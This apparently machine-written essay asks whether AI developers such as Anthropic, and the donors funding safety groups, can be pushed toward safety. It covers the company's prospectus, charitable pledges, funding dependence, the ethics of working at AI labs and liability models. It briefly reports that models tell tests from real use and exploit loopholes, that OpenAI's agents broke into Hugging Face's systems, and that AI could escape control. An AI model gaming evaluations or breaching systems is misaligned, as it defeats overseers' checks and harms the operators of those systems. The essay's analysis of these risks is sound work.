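# Whether AI developers and their donors can be pressured toward safety while they drive the risk

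## AI developers, safety donors and the dilemma between them

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people who run several of them say that such systems could one day kill vast numbers of people or escape human control. Researchers and campaigners outside the companies work to prevent this, but much of their funding comes from people who founded, financed or work for the same companies. People who share the fear disagree sharply about whether people with such ties to a company can push it toward safety or mostly improve its reputation.

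Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, is the clearest case. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document in which a company must describe its finances and risks before it sells shares to the public. The prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in the filing of its rival SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and conceded that its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) discusses this concession alongside the company's need to build the best models on the market. The seven founders also repeated in the filing a pledge to give 80% of their shares to charity, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values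 at $112 billion at the offer price.

The founders have not chosen the recipients, but some of the wealth Anthropic creates will probably reach groups that scrutinise Anthropic and its rivals. Anyone who wants those groups to be funded therefore has a reason to hope Anthropic's share price rises, which mostly happens when investors expect the company to build more powerful models and sell more of them.

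### Who builds frontier AI, and the reasons they give

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind) lead, with Meta, SpaceX and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot some way behind. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

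Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, chiefly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, former employees told Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). The founders hoped for a race to the top, in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them. The feared alternative is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might.

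Developers can also point to their rivals as a reason not to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also found that its business plan relies on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This is an argument about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. If others would build the same thing anyway, abstaining achieves little. But every developer can make this argument at the same time, and if all of them act on it, none slows down.

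### The builder, the investor and the employee

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is both an AI developer and a donor. He runs the company, warns about its product and has pledged most of his stake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei could fulfil his pledge without losing his power over the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder who keeps as little as 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the listing still helps to decide how the founders' controlling share votes.

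Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and also funds AI safety. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, formed Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), which has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. A spokesperson said the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit from it personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Although this removes their private gain, the nonprofit can still give away more when its Anthropic shares are worth more.

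Employees are a third group. Each has far less money, but together they have a great deal. About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares to charity through a scheme in which the company adds its own. For longer-serving employees the match is three to one, so a pledge of 100 shares brings charities 400. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) noted that many of these employees, like many of the founders, have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good and considers AI safety one of them.

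One person can hold several of these roles at once. Jared Kaplan is a founder of Anthropic, its chief science officer and one of the seven who made the pledge. An engineer there may be a shareholder, a donor and a critic of the company.

### From a valuation to a safety group's budget

The money travels along a chain like this:

**company's valuation → value of a donor's shares → gifts to a foundation or fund → grants for AI safety → one group's budget**

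Each arrow stands for a fraction. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company is worth $1 trillion and a donor owns 1% of it, or $10 billion. The donor gives away half of that over ten years, or $500 million a year. A fifth of the gifts, $100 million a year, goes to AI safety, and one research group receives 1% of that, or $1 million a year. If the share price halves and the fractions stay the same, the group receives $500,000 a year.

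The first link is already visible at Anthropic. One estimate put its charitable commitments at about $156 billion when the shares traded near $95. That estimate included a company fund and employees' matched gifts but not the founders' pledge. A few days later the price was $87.64, and Canelakes calculated that the same commitments were worth $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by roughly $1.6 billion.

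The later steps are slower and much less certain. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will put them into donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors set money aside for charity and decide later where it goes. American law does not require these funds to pay out a minimum each year. No one has said how much of the money will go to AI safety, and charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animals are preparing for the same windfall.

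Safety nonprofits such as Redwood Research are at the far end of the chain. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". That overstates the case for the existing grant, since Coefficient Giving's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook, and Redwood was investigating a rival of the AI company he had invested in. The description fits future funding better. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both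 go public.

AI developers also pay for outside research themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant programme for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explained its $7.5 million contribution by saying that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe.

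Any of these routes can produce funding dependence, which is reliance on a donor strong enough to affect what a group studies, says or leaves unsaid. Even if the donor asks for nothing, a director who hopes for a grant next year may soften a report this year, before receiving any money and perhaps without noticing. The size of the grant matters less than how hard it would be to replace. A group with several funders can risk displeasing one of them, but it has less protection if their wealth depends on the same few companies. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, gathered more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several others, including a fund supported by an association of frontier developers, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

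### Exit, voice and leverage

Engagement means trying to change a company or donor while working for it, funding it, owning it, advising it or taking its money. In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman named the two basic ways to press an organisation. Exit means leaving, by resigning, selling shares or boycotting the product, and voice means staying and demanding change. Both occurred at Anthropic within a few days in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). One researcher quit and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague then said publicly that the chance of human extinction from AI was above 10%.

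Whether pressure on an AI developer works depends on leverage, meaning the harm someone can do to the company, or the benefit they can withhold, if it refuses a demand. A purely self-interested company gives way when refusing would leave it worse off than complying. It will also discount a threat it does not believe, so an engineer who has threatened to resign three times and stayed has lost most of her leverage.

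| Who can press | What they can withhold or impose |
| --- | --- |
| Staff | Their labour and know-how; public warnings |
| Boards | Approval of plans; the chief executive's job |
| Investors | New capital; their votes |
| Customers | Revenue |
| Donors | Grants to outside groups; their endorsement of the company |
| Campaigners | Protest and damage to the company's reputation |
| Insurers | Cover, or cover at a bearable price |
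| Courts | Damages and orders to stop or disclose |
| Governments | Contracts and export permission; fines and new laws |

These powers are very unequal, and a company's own rules can reduce them. At Anthropic, the founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders vote on only a few matters, though Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. A pension fund that buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange can therefore sell them easily but has hardly any say in how the company is run.

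Large customers are better placed to put pressure on developers. Anthropic told investors that a large part of its revenue comes from a small number of customers and distribution channels, including SpaceX and Microsoft, which also compete with it, and that losing even one big customer could hurt it. But customers can also use this leverage for purposes other than safety. Fortune (2026) reported that the US defence department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use of Claude, not over catastrophic risk. Anthropic held a record share sale five months after that report, so losing the business of even a customer that large did not cripple it.

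A donor who funds a grant with shares in an AI company gains leverage over the group that receives the grant, but almost none over the company.

### A changed statement, a changed practice, a lower risk

Pressure can change what an AI company says, such as its promises, policies or wording, and what it does, such as delaying a release or letting outsiders test a model first. It can also reduce the chance or scale of a catastrophe, measured across all developers and not just the one under pressure.

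Companies under pressure usually change their statements first because statements are easy to change. If a company yields whenever refusing would hurt it more than complying, a little pressure will get a sentence onto its website, but a six-month delay may take a great deal. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that some 30 governments support, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025, and most such measures remain voluntary. These policies set out which tests and safeguards a company requires as its models grow more capable. Safetywashing means using the language or appearance of safety to win trust without reducing risk to match. A voluntary policy is not proof of safetywashing, since a company may keep its promises without a law to compel it.

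A company's statements about safety and its practices need separate evidence, as a case from Britain shows. While Anthropic was promoting its "strongest safeguards", the *Financial Times* reported that the AI Security Institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A government spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. These accounts can all be true, because a company can have either strong safeguards or outside testing without the other.

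Donors' promises should also be distinguished from their actions and the results. Anthropic describes the founders' pledge in its prospectus as voluntary and revocable. Transferring shares to a charity would put the pledge into practice, but the size of the gift would not show whether the charity's work made a catastrophe less likely.

A real change of practice can also fail to reduce the risk. Suppose that, under pressure, a developer doubles the time it spends testing each model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so the extra testing may miss a real danger. If the tests do work and the developer holds the model back, a rival may release one just as dangerous a month later. The extra testing might even reassure customers and investors enough to pay for a faster successor, though it might equally catch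 a flaw that would have killed people.

Outsiders can check a company's statements in an afternoon, but they need access to the company or a leak to check its practices. They can only estimate the risk, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, so there is no accident rate to track as there is with aircraft.

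## Arguments about joining AI companies and taking their money

Nobody can measure how much one employee or one grant changes the risk of a catastrophe, so people deciding whether to take the job or the money have to rely on argument. Many of them turn to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in 2024) concludes that "it's complicated". It says such a job may be the most useful one some readers could take, but that some of these jobs might do extreme harm.

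### The case for working inside

Safety researchers who join AI companies mostly want access. A method for controlling AI models has to work on the most capable ones, which outsiders often can't study until they are released. Researchers inside a company have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. Those who design safety rules also work near the people who will have to follow them. In *Career update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained that he chose Anthropic over founding a nonprofit or applying for a university post mainly because he expected to have the most impact in the near term at a company that trains large models.

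Research done inside a company also reaches its products faster. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a frontier developer's safety team explains that someone at the company has to read an outsider's work, think it good enough to change their own plans, and then use it. An insider has a manager whose job includes making that case. The difference matters more if very powerful AI is only a few years away. But the researcher concedes that most of the promising lines of safety research began outside the companies. Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developer. Inside access seems to matter more for testing and adopting ideas than for coming up with them.

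Employees may also influence what the company does by writing its safety rules, guarding its models against theft or objecting. In the first version of its review, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards as one of three main advantages of joining. A year later it dropped that item, and the revised review treats influence over a company's culture as a possible bonus but a poor reason to join. Staff do have power when they act together. Their support got Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI's chief executive after the board dismissed him in 2023, though they were not acting to improve safety.

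The most ambitious argument for joining an AI company rests on the company's influence more than the employee's. A careful company at the frontier can show that a safety practice is compatible with selling a leading model. Its rivals then have to explain to staff, customers and regulators why they lack the practice, and some adopt it. The company could thus lower the risk from competitors that would ignore an outside critic. It could also lobby for regulation with the authority of a developer and give credible warnings about its own product. Because this influence depends on staying near the frontier, the argument implies that anyone who helps the company succeed, even an accountant, helps safety.

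The usual example of such a race to the top is the "responsible scaling policy" that Anthropic published in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year, and 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's example seems to have influenced them. This is decent evidence that companies will copy each other's policy documents, but much weaker evidence that one would accept a real loss by holding back and that its rivals would follow. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also points out that the argument cannot be true of every developer at once. At most one or two companies can be the careful ones whose success makes everyone safer, and employees at each have a motive to think it is theirs.

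The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for joining while accepting most of the critics' beliefs. He spent about seven years studying AI risk at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, then joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He added that no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

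He joined anyway, for two reasons. He thinks the good Anthropic is unusually likely to do, such as sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, outweighs its part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also thinks a job can be right even at a company that does more harm than good, as long as the employee's own work does more good than harm. The second reason is stronger because it would still hold if he changed his mind about Anthropic, but it covers far fewer people, since it applies easily to a safety researcher and hardly at all to a sales manager.

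### Objections and replies

Frontier developers build the systems that the objectors fear, and most of their employees help. 80,000 Hours largely agrees. Its staff think that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in marketing and product design, speed up AI progress, and they call it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly has this effect. People still disagree about whether to take safety jobs.

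Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, rejected those as well. He argued that techniques for inspecting models and making them follow instructions also help engineers turn them into products. He added that research into dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them, and that managers can move a safety researcher onto other work. A well-known example that supports his argument is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. Many researchers regard it as a safety technique, and it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours concedes the example but still guesses that a lot of research on making models behave as intended lowers the risk on balance.

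Replying to Remmelt, Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if these companies did no safety work at all. Remmelt said he would welcome employees who narrowed the systems' intended uses, as engineers do with other dangerous machines. But he thought that if safety researchers cannot hope to keep up with the growth of the models, their jobs are close to ceremonial and the companies should not fill them. Shiller did not find it at all obvious that the work was ceremonial. Much of the disagreement is about whether safety research can keep pace with the models, and if it cannot, better access to them is worth little.

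Some defenders question whether speed is so bad. If developers slow down while chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, the eventual jump in capability could be more sudden, because a large stock of computing power would be available to the first company to use it. This is the "hardware overhang" argument, which 80,000 Hours treats as a real consideration. Remmelt replied that growth in the supply of chips depends on demand from AI companies, which were buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them and so gave it a strong reason to expand. That seems right, so a slowdown across the industry would probably slow the build-up of chips too, though perhaps not by as much.

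A second worry is legitimacy. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, reassure customers and argue against stricter laws, whether or not the team's research makes the models safer. Oliver Habryka, who ran shared offices for AI safety researchers and closed them partly over such concerns, described Anthropic's plan as winning a seat at the table and then being more careful than everyone else there. He wrote that the plan depends on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without that trust it only adds another competitor to the race. Carlsmith accepts that joining Anthropic signals some approval, and responds by publishing how much he approves of and where he disagrees. This helps readers who look him up, but most people who hear that a well-known critic has joined Anthropic will not read several thousand words of qualifications. A commenter on *Reasons for and against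 working on technical AI safety* observed that outside groups doing similar research run many of the same risks, including safetywashing, and sometimes take the industry's grants.

Remmelt objected that 80,000 Hours advertised jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as "handpicked" for tackling the world's most pressing problems, although some involved product development or technical support. Its staff defended the policy, but they took down two of the listings he had named and restored missing links to their warnings about such jobs.

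People's views also change at work, often without an argument that would have persuaded them beforehand. The researcher in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* warns that new employees should expect to drift toward the typical opinion of the people around them. The typical employee of a frontier developer may be less worried about future systems than someone who joined out of fear of them. Money adds to the pressure. Shares paid out over several years reward employees for staying, and until May 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours advises people who join anyway to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit.

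Carlsmith's answer is partly that he published his main views before he joined, so that he and others can notice if they shift. He also agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for writing about his work there. But he declined to promise that he would never come to agree with his new colleagues, since they might be right about something. His refusal is reasonable, though it makes drift hard to detect, because someone who has drifted will think they have learned something.

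His decision to accept Anthropic shares drew more criticism. One commenter argued that a person who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of the shares hardly affected decisions, and that friends, status and the wish to belong mattered more. Another reader pointed out that people are not aware of everything that sways them. Self-reports cannot settle how much the shares matter, but if the employee is right, paying safety staff in cash instead would leave the stronger influences in place.

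People who join an AI company hoping to warn the public may be too junior to see the evidence they need, because companies that fear leaks show their most sensitive findings to few people and rarely to new recruits. A whistleblower can usually act only once, since a company that isn't allowed to fire her can still move her away from secret work. Danger may also build up gradually, without a moment that would convince outsiders, leaving a would-be whistleblower waiting for better evidence.

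Shiller still thought insiders were useful, because their written objections leave a record that could matter later and engineers who eat lunch every day with a worried colleague probably take the risk more seriously. Remmelt's answer depended on whistleblowing. He could believe that safety staff did some good overall if employees really did expose bad practice. He urged employees to start with present harms, such as the copying of personal data or the mistreatment of low-paid data workers, rather than wait for proof of a threat to humanity. Junior staff can see such harms too, which partly answers the point about seniority.

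80,000 Hours' more recent page *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier developers that their influence "may disappear soon". (One likely reason, which the page does not give, is that AI is taking over more of their work.) The page cites OpenAI employees whose objections to the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. Its other two examples, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI. Leung became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo co-wrote the influential forecast *AI 2027*. Both careers suggest that working at an AI company can be valuable mainly for what someone does afterwards, with knowledge and a reputation they could not easily have gained elsewhere.

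### Who would do the job otherwise

The counterfactual impact of taking a job depends on who would otherwise fill it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant's safety work would remove 3 units of risk and her capabilities work would add 2, for a net reduction of 1. If she declines, the company hires someone who would do half as much safety work and 90% as much capabilities work, removing 1.5 units and adding 1.8, for a net increase of 0.3. Risk is therefore 1.3 units lower if she takes the job than if she declines it.

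Now suppose that her safety work would remove only 1 unit and that nobody else would fill the post. She removes 1 unit, adds 2, and leaves the world 1 unit worse off. In general:

**net risk removed = S × (1 − s) − C × (1 − c)**

Here S is the risk her safety work removes, C is the risk her capability work adds, and s and c are the shares of S and C that would happen without her. The two cases differ in both the quality of her safety work and the availability of a replacement, so it helps to vary them separately.

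| Risk removed by her safety work | If she declines | Extra risk removed | Extra risk added | Net effect of taking the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 units | A replacement takes the job | 1.5 | 0.2 | Removes 1.3 |
| 3 units | The post stays empty | 3 | 2 | Removes 1 |
| 1 unit | A replacement takes the job | 0.5 | 0.2 | Removes 0.3 |
| 1 unit | The post stays empty | 1 | 2 | Adds 1 |

If her safety work is worth 3 units, she should take the job in both cases. If it is worth only 1, whether she does good or harm by joining depends on how much of the capability work would happen without her. If her replacement would do half of her safety work, she breaks even when the replacement would do 75% of the capability work, and does harm when the replacement would do less. Even an excellent safety researcher can do harm if the next candidate is nearly as good. Someone who removes 3 units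 of risk, but whose replacement would do 95% of the same safety work, adds only 0.15 units of safety against 0.2 units of added risk.

The real shares are hard to know, but hiring offers some clues. Many more people want to join safety teams than the companies can hire, according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, so the next candidate may be almost as good. For other technical jobs, 80,000 Hours reads high salaries and fast hiring as signs that talent is scarce, in which case an extra engineer means more work gets done. It adds that a job offer is itself evidence that the company expects less from the next person on its list. The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway therefore seems weakest for the engineers who need it most, those building more powerful models.

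The example leaves out what the applicant would otherwise do. If she could remove 2 units at a nonprofit that tests models, taking the job in the table's first row would leave the world 0.7 units worse off. The example also leaves out what the replacement would otherwise do and any effect on the company's reputation.

### Shame and the pace of the race

Replacement is also a problem for campaigners, because a company that yields to them may be overtaken by one that does not. In 2022 Scott Alexander argued on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a campaign to shame AI developers would mostly harm "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he wrote, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook that cared less about safety, or to China. He asked readers to choose between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook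 in 2044 and China in 2048, and stressed that he had made up the dates. He also expected a hostile campaign to end the safety movement's good relations with AI researchers and with companies that were paying for serious safety teams.

But the companies that can be shamed were also the leaders, and the same three still lead four years later. On Alexander's dates, OpenAI would reach superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook in 2044. If campaigners delay OpenAI by three years, it still gets there first, in 2043, and everyone has three more years to prepare. Facebook overtakes it only if the delay exceeds four years, and even then superintelligence arrives four years later than it would have. A delay shorter than the lead therefore does not change who gets there first. A longer one gives everyone more time but lets a less careful company win, and Alexander allowed that enough extra time might be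 worth it.

The date for Facebook might also move. Followers copy leaders' methods, and investors fund followers because the leaders have shown that the work can be profitable, so slowing the leaders would probably slow the followers somewhat. Alexander's own account of the history supports the idea that leaders affect how fast others move. He noted that people worried about AI safety had founded all three companies, and that OpenAI's founding had probably started a race with DeepMind.

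Alexander's argument is more persuasive when the lead is short. If a rival is three months behind, the leader can't be delayed much without being overtaken. The argument also applies mainly to demands to slow down, since a company loses little of its lead by letting outsiders test its models or by protecting employees who speak up. And it depends on the leaders staying more careful than their rivals, which Alexander doubted even then. He thought it "probably only a matter of time" before Anthropic built what it had warned about.

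### Complicity

Some people think it is wrong to take part in a grave wrong, even if doing so improves the outcome. The researcher in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* finds it reasonable to feel bad about working for a company that builds dangerous technology, even in a job that promotes safety. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it instead.

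The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin analysed this kind of involvement in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argued that people are complicit when they knowingly contribute to a wrong that someone else commits. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for their contribution, how much it adds to the wrong and how far they share the wrongdoer's purpose. Complicity always counts against an action, but other reasons can outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin drew on humanitarian work, where an aid worker may be right to stay in a camp and keep refugees alive, yet still be complicit because the food also feeds the militia that controls the camp.

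These tests give very different results for different jobs at a frontier developer. An engineer who makes the next model more powerful contributes directly and shares the company's purpose. A researcher who looks for dangerous flaws contributes less and may share the purpose only in part. A sales manager may share it fully but understand the risk poorly. The fact that someone else would have taken the job does not make any of them less involved, just as a getaway driver has still helped with a robbery even if a friend would have driven instead.

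An employee can be complicit only if the company is doing something wrong. If building frontier AI is a reasonable risk to take for large benefits, an employee is no more complicit than an engineer at an aircraft manufacturer. People who think the company is gambling with everyone's lives without asking them will judge the employee differently. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be able to impose this risk, but he works for Anthropic, which may be doing so. He argues that safety staff can act rightly even at companies he trusts less than Anthropic, judged by moral rules as well as by results. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours said it was unsure whether its test for harmful jobs covered work on AI capabilities. It also noted that on many moral views, failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one, which would be a reason to take a job that could prevent one.

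Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies at the University of Cambridge, argues that a few identifiable groups, which he calls "agents of doom", produce most catastrophic risk. *Agents of doom*, a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk about an article he wrote for the BBC, quotes him as saying that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies have "secretive, unchecked, power" in common. In a later profile, Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he described the corporations among these groups as psychopathic.

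Frontier AI fits the first part of Kemp's argument well because it has few developers. Responsibility is not spread among millions of people, as it is with car exhaust, and campaigners know whom to approach. Each employee and investor also contributes more than they would in an industry with many companies. Kemp's claim about psychopathy adds little, because a company run by decent people may race for fear of losing to someone worse. If competition drives the behaviour, replacing one company's leaders would change less than his label suggests. But his concern about unchecked power applies whatever the leaders' character, and it supports outside testing and public rules for careful companies as much as for reckless ones.

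### Money in better hands

The argument for taking a wrongdoer's money is that a charity would put it to better use than the donor, who would otherwise keep it or spend it on something worse. The journalist Kelsey Piper described a version of this argument after the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned out to have taken gifts from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Freethought Blogs' *The ethics of accepting ‘anonymous’ donations from bad actors* (2019) quotes her explaining the argument that an anonymous gift puts the money to better use without giving the donor prestige, because the public never learns of it.

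MIT tried to take Jeffrey Epstein's money without giving him publicity, but failed. Between 2002 and 2017 he gave the university ten gifts totalling $850,000, nine of them after his 2008 conviction. MIT Technology Review reported that administrators accepted the donations on condition that they stayed anonymous and that Epstein did not publicise them. According to ProMarket's *The Epstein Report*, he took credit for them in press releases anyway and visited the campus nine times, where he met senior professors. The condition was hard to enforce because MIT could not have complained publicly without revealing the gifts itself.

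The affair led Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and a friend of the MIT laboratory director who had accepted some of the money, to sort donors into four types in a September 2019 essay. The first was people whose wealth comes from "nothing but doing good", and he named Tom Hanks and Taylor Swift. The second, as Philanthropy Daily summarised it, was companies that may do good or harm, such as Google and Facebook. The third was criminals whose wealth does not come from their crimes, and he put Epstein in this group. The fourth was donors whose wealth comes from "clearly wrongful or harmful or immoral behavior". His examples were the tobacco company RJ Reynolds, the Sackler family, whose fortune came from opioid painkillers, and the Koch family, for their part in blocking climate laws.

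Lessig thought that institutions should always refuse the last group. If they took money from criminals like Epstein at all, they should do so only anonymously, so that the donor could not buy respectability. Many readers took this as a defence of secret gifts. But he had concluded in the same essay that accepting Epstein's money was a mistake "even if anonymous", as he insisted in *LESSIG v NYT* when he sued the *New York Times* over its headline. He reasoned that such secrets rarely last, and told *The Harvard Crimson* that when this one came out, it would hurt Epstein's victims and other women who had suffered abuse.

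A donor who grew rich by lawfully building frontier AI does not fit neatly into any of these groups. Google, which Lessig put among the companies that may do good or harm, is now a frontier developer. Legality is not enough for Lessig, who wanted universities to refuse money from cigarettes and oil even though selling both is legal. His worst category requires that the harm be clear. People who think that AI companies are gambling with human extinction will put their founders there, while people who think that Anthropic makes the world safer will put its founders close to Taylor Swift. How people classify these donors therefore depends mostly on what they already think of the companies. A critic at Philanthropy Daily made a related complaint, that Lessig was arrogant to decide for everyone else which law-abiding businesses are too harmful to take money from.

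AI donors differ from all of Lessig's examples in two ways. First, the catastrophe has not happened, so the recipient has to ask how the gift will affect the risk as well as whether the money is tainted. Second, the recipient's work may concern the source of the donor's wealth. Epstein's money came with a terrible association, but nobody expected the MIT Media Lab to investigate him. A group that tests Anthropic's models with money from Anthropic's founders would have to judge the company its next grant depends on.

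Lessig said in a discussion at the Knight First Amendment Institute that the US Congress would be corrupt even if no member took a bribe, because its dependence on money pulls it away from the people it should represent. Funding dependence could corrupt a safety group in the same way.

Anonymous donations, which were meant to stop donors from buying a reputation, would make the conflict of interest worse, because readers of a safety group's reports could not allow for it. Naming a donor does give it some credit for caring about safety, but readers can discount that credit more easily than a bias they do not know about. Publishing every grant without thanks or ceremony therefore seems the better choice.

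Refusing the money would put little pressure on the company, since the donor can give it to someone else and the company loses no revenue. Refusal does protect the group's own judgement, but how much this matters depends on the group's work. A malaria charity that accepts Anthropic shares improves the donors' reputation somewhat, but it can still report honestly on the mosquito nets it distributes. The same gift is a much greater threat to the judgement of a group that may have to tell the public that Anthropic's next model is too dangerous to release.

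## Economic models of safety investment under competition

Economists have built mathematical models of what an AI developer gains or loses when it takes a risk. The models are too simple to predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do next year, but they help show which assumptions an argument about pressure depends on. The most important assumption is whether a company's rivals also slow down when it does, or take the market from it.

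### One company and the harm it does not pay for

Even a company with no rivals may release a model it should have held back, because its profit does not account for externalities, the harms and benefits to other people that the company neither pays for nor is paid for. Customers usually get more from a good model than they pay for it, and the victims of a dangerous one may lose far more than the company will pay them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out when these two effects cancel.

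This example uses invented numbers for a single release. If the model is safe, the company makes a profit of 10 and consumers gain a further 20. If it is unsafe, it does harm worth 500, of which the company has to pay 5. The model has a 10% chance of being unsafe.

| | If safe (90%) | If unsafe (10%) | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |
| Society | +30 | −500 | −23 |

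The company releases the model, although society would be better off if it didn't. With a liability of only 5, the company would release it at any risk below 67%, while society would benefit only if the risk were below about 6%.

A higher liability brings the two into line. Call the profit B, the consumers' gain C, the total harm D, the company's liability L and the chance of an unsafe model p. The company releases if (1 − p) × B is greater than p × L. Society benefits if (1 − p) × (B + C) is greater than p × D. These tests agree at every level of risk only if L = D × B ÷ (B + C), which here is 500 × 10 ÷ 30, or about 167. Choi and his co-authors write the same condition as a comparison of the two externalities:

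**(D − L) ÷ L = C ÷ B**

The harm that the company doesn't pay for, divided by its liability, must equal the consumers' gain divided by the company's profit. With a liability of 167, both ratios are 2. The company now expects to lose 7.7 if it releases the model, a third of society's loss, so it holds the model back.

The right figure is 167 rather than 500 because a company that had to pay for all the harm would bear the whole loss but collect only a third of the benefit, so it would be too cautious. At a risk of 4%, society would gain 8.8 from the release, but under full liability the company would expect to lose 10.4. The formula gives companies a reason to exaggerate what consumers gain, because larger gains lower the recommended liability.

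In the full model, the company can also wait one period and test its AI model. The test never flags a safe model as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. The same liability still aligns the company's timing with society's. If the two periods matter equally and the test catches fewer than half of unsafe models, the option to test makes no difference, and the company either releases at once or never does. Release is then the better test, because the company learns for certain whether the model is safe and can withdraw an unsafe one before it does more damage. This reasoning fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not an AI system that has escaped human control, because nobody can withdraw it.

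### Bankruptcy and insurance

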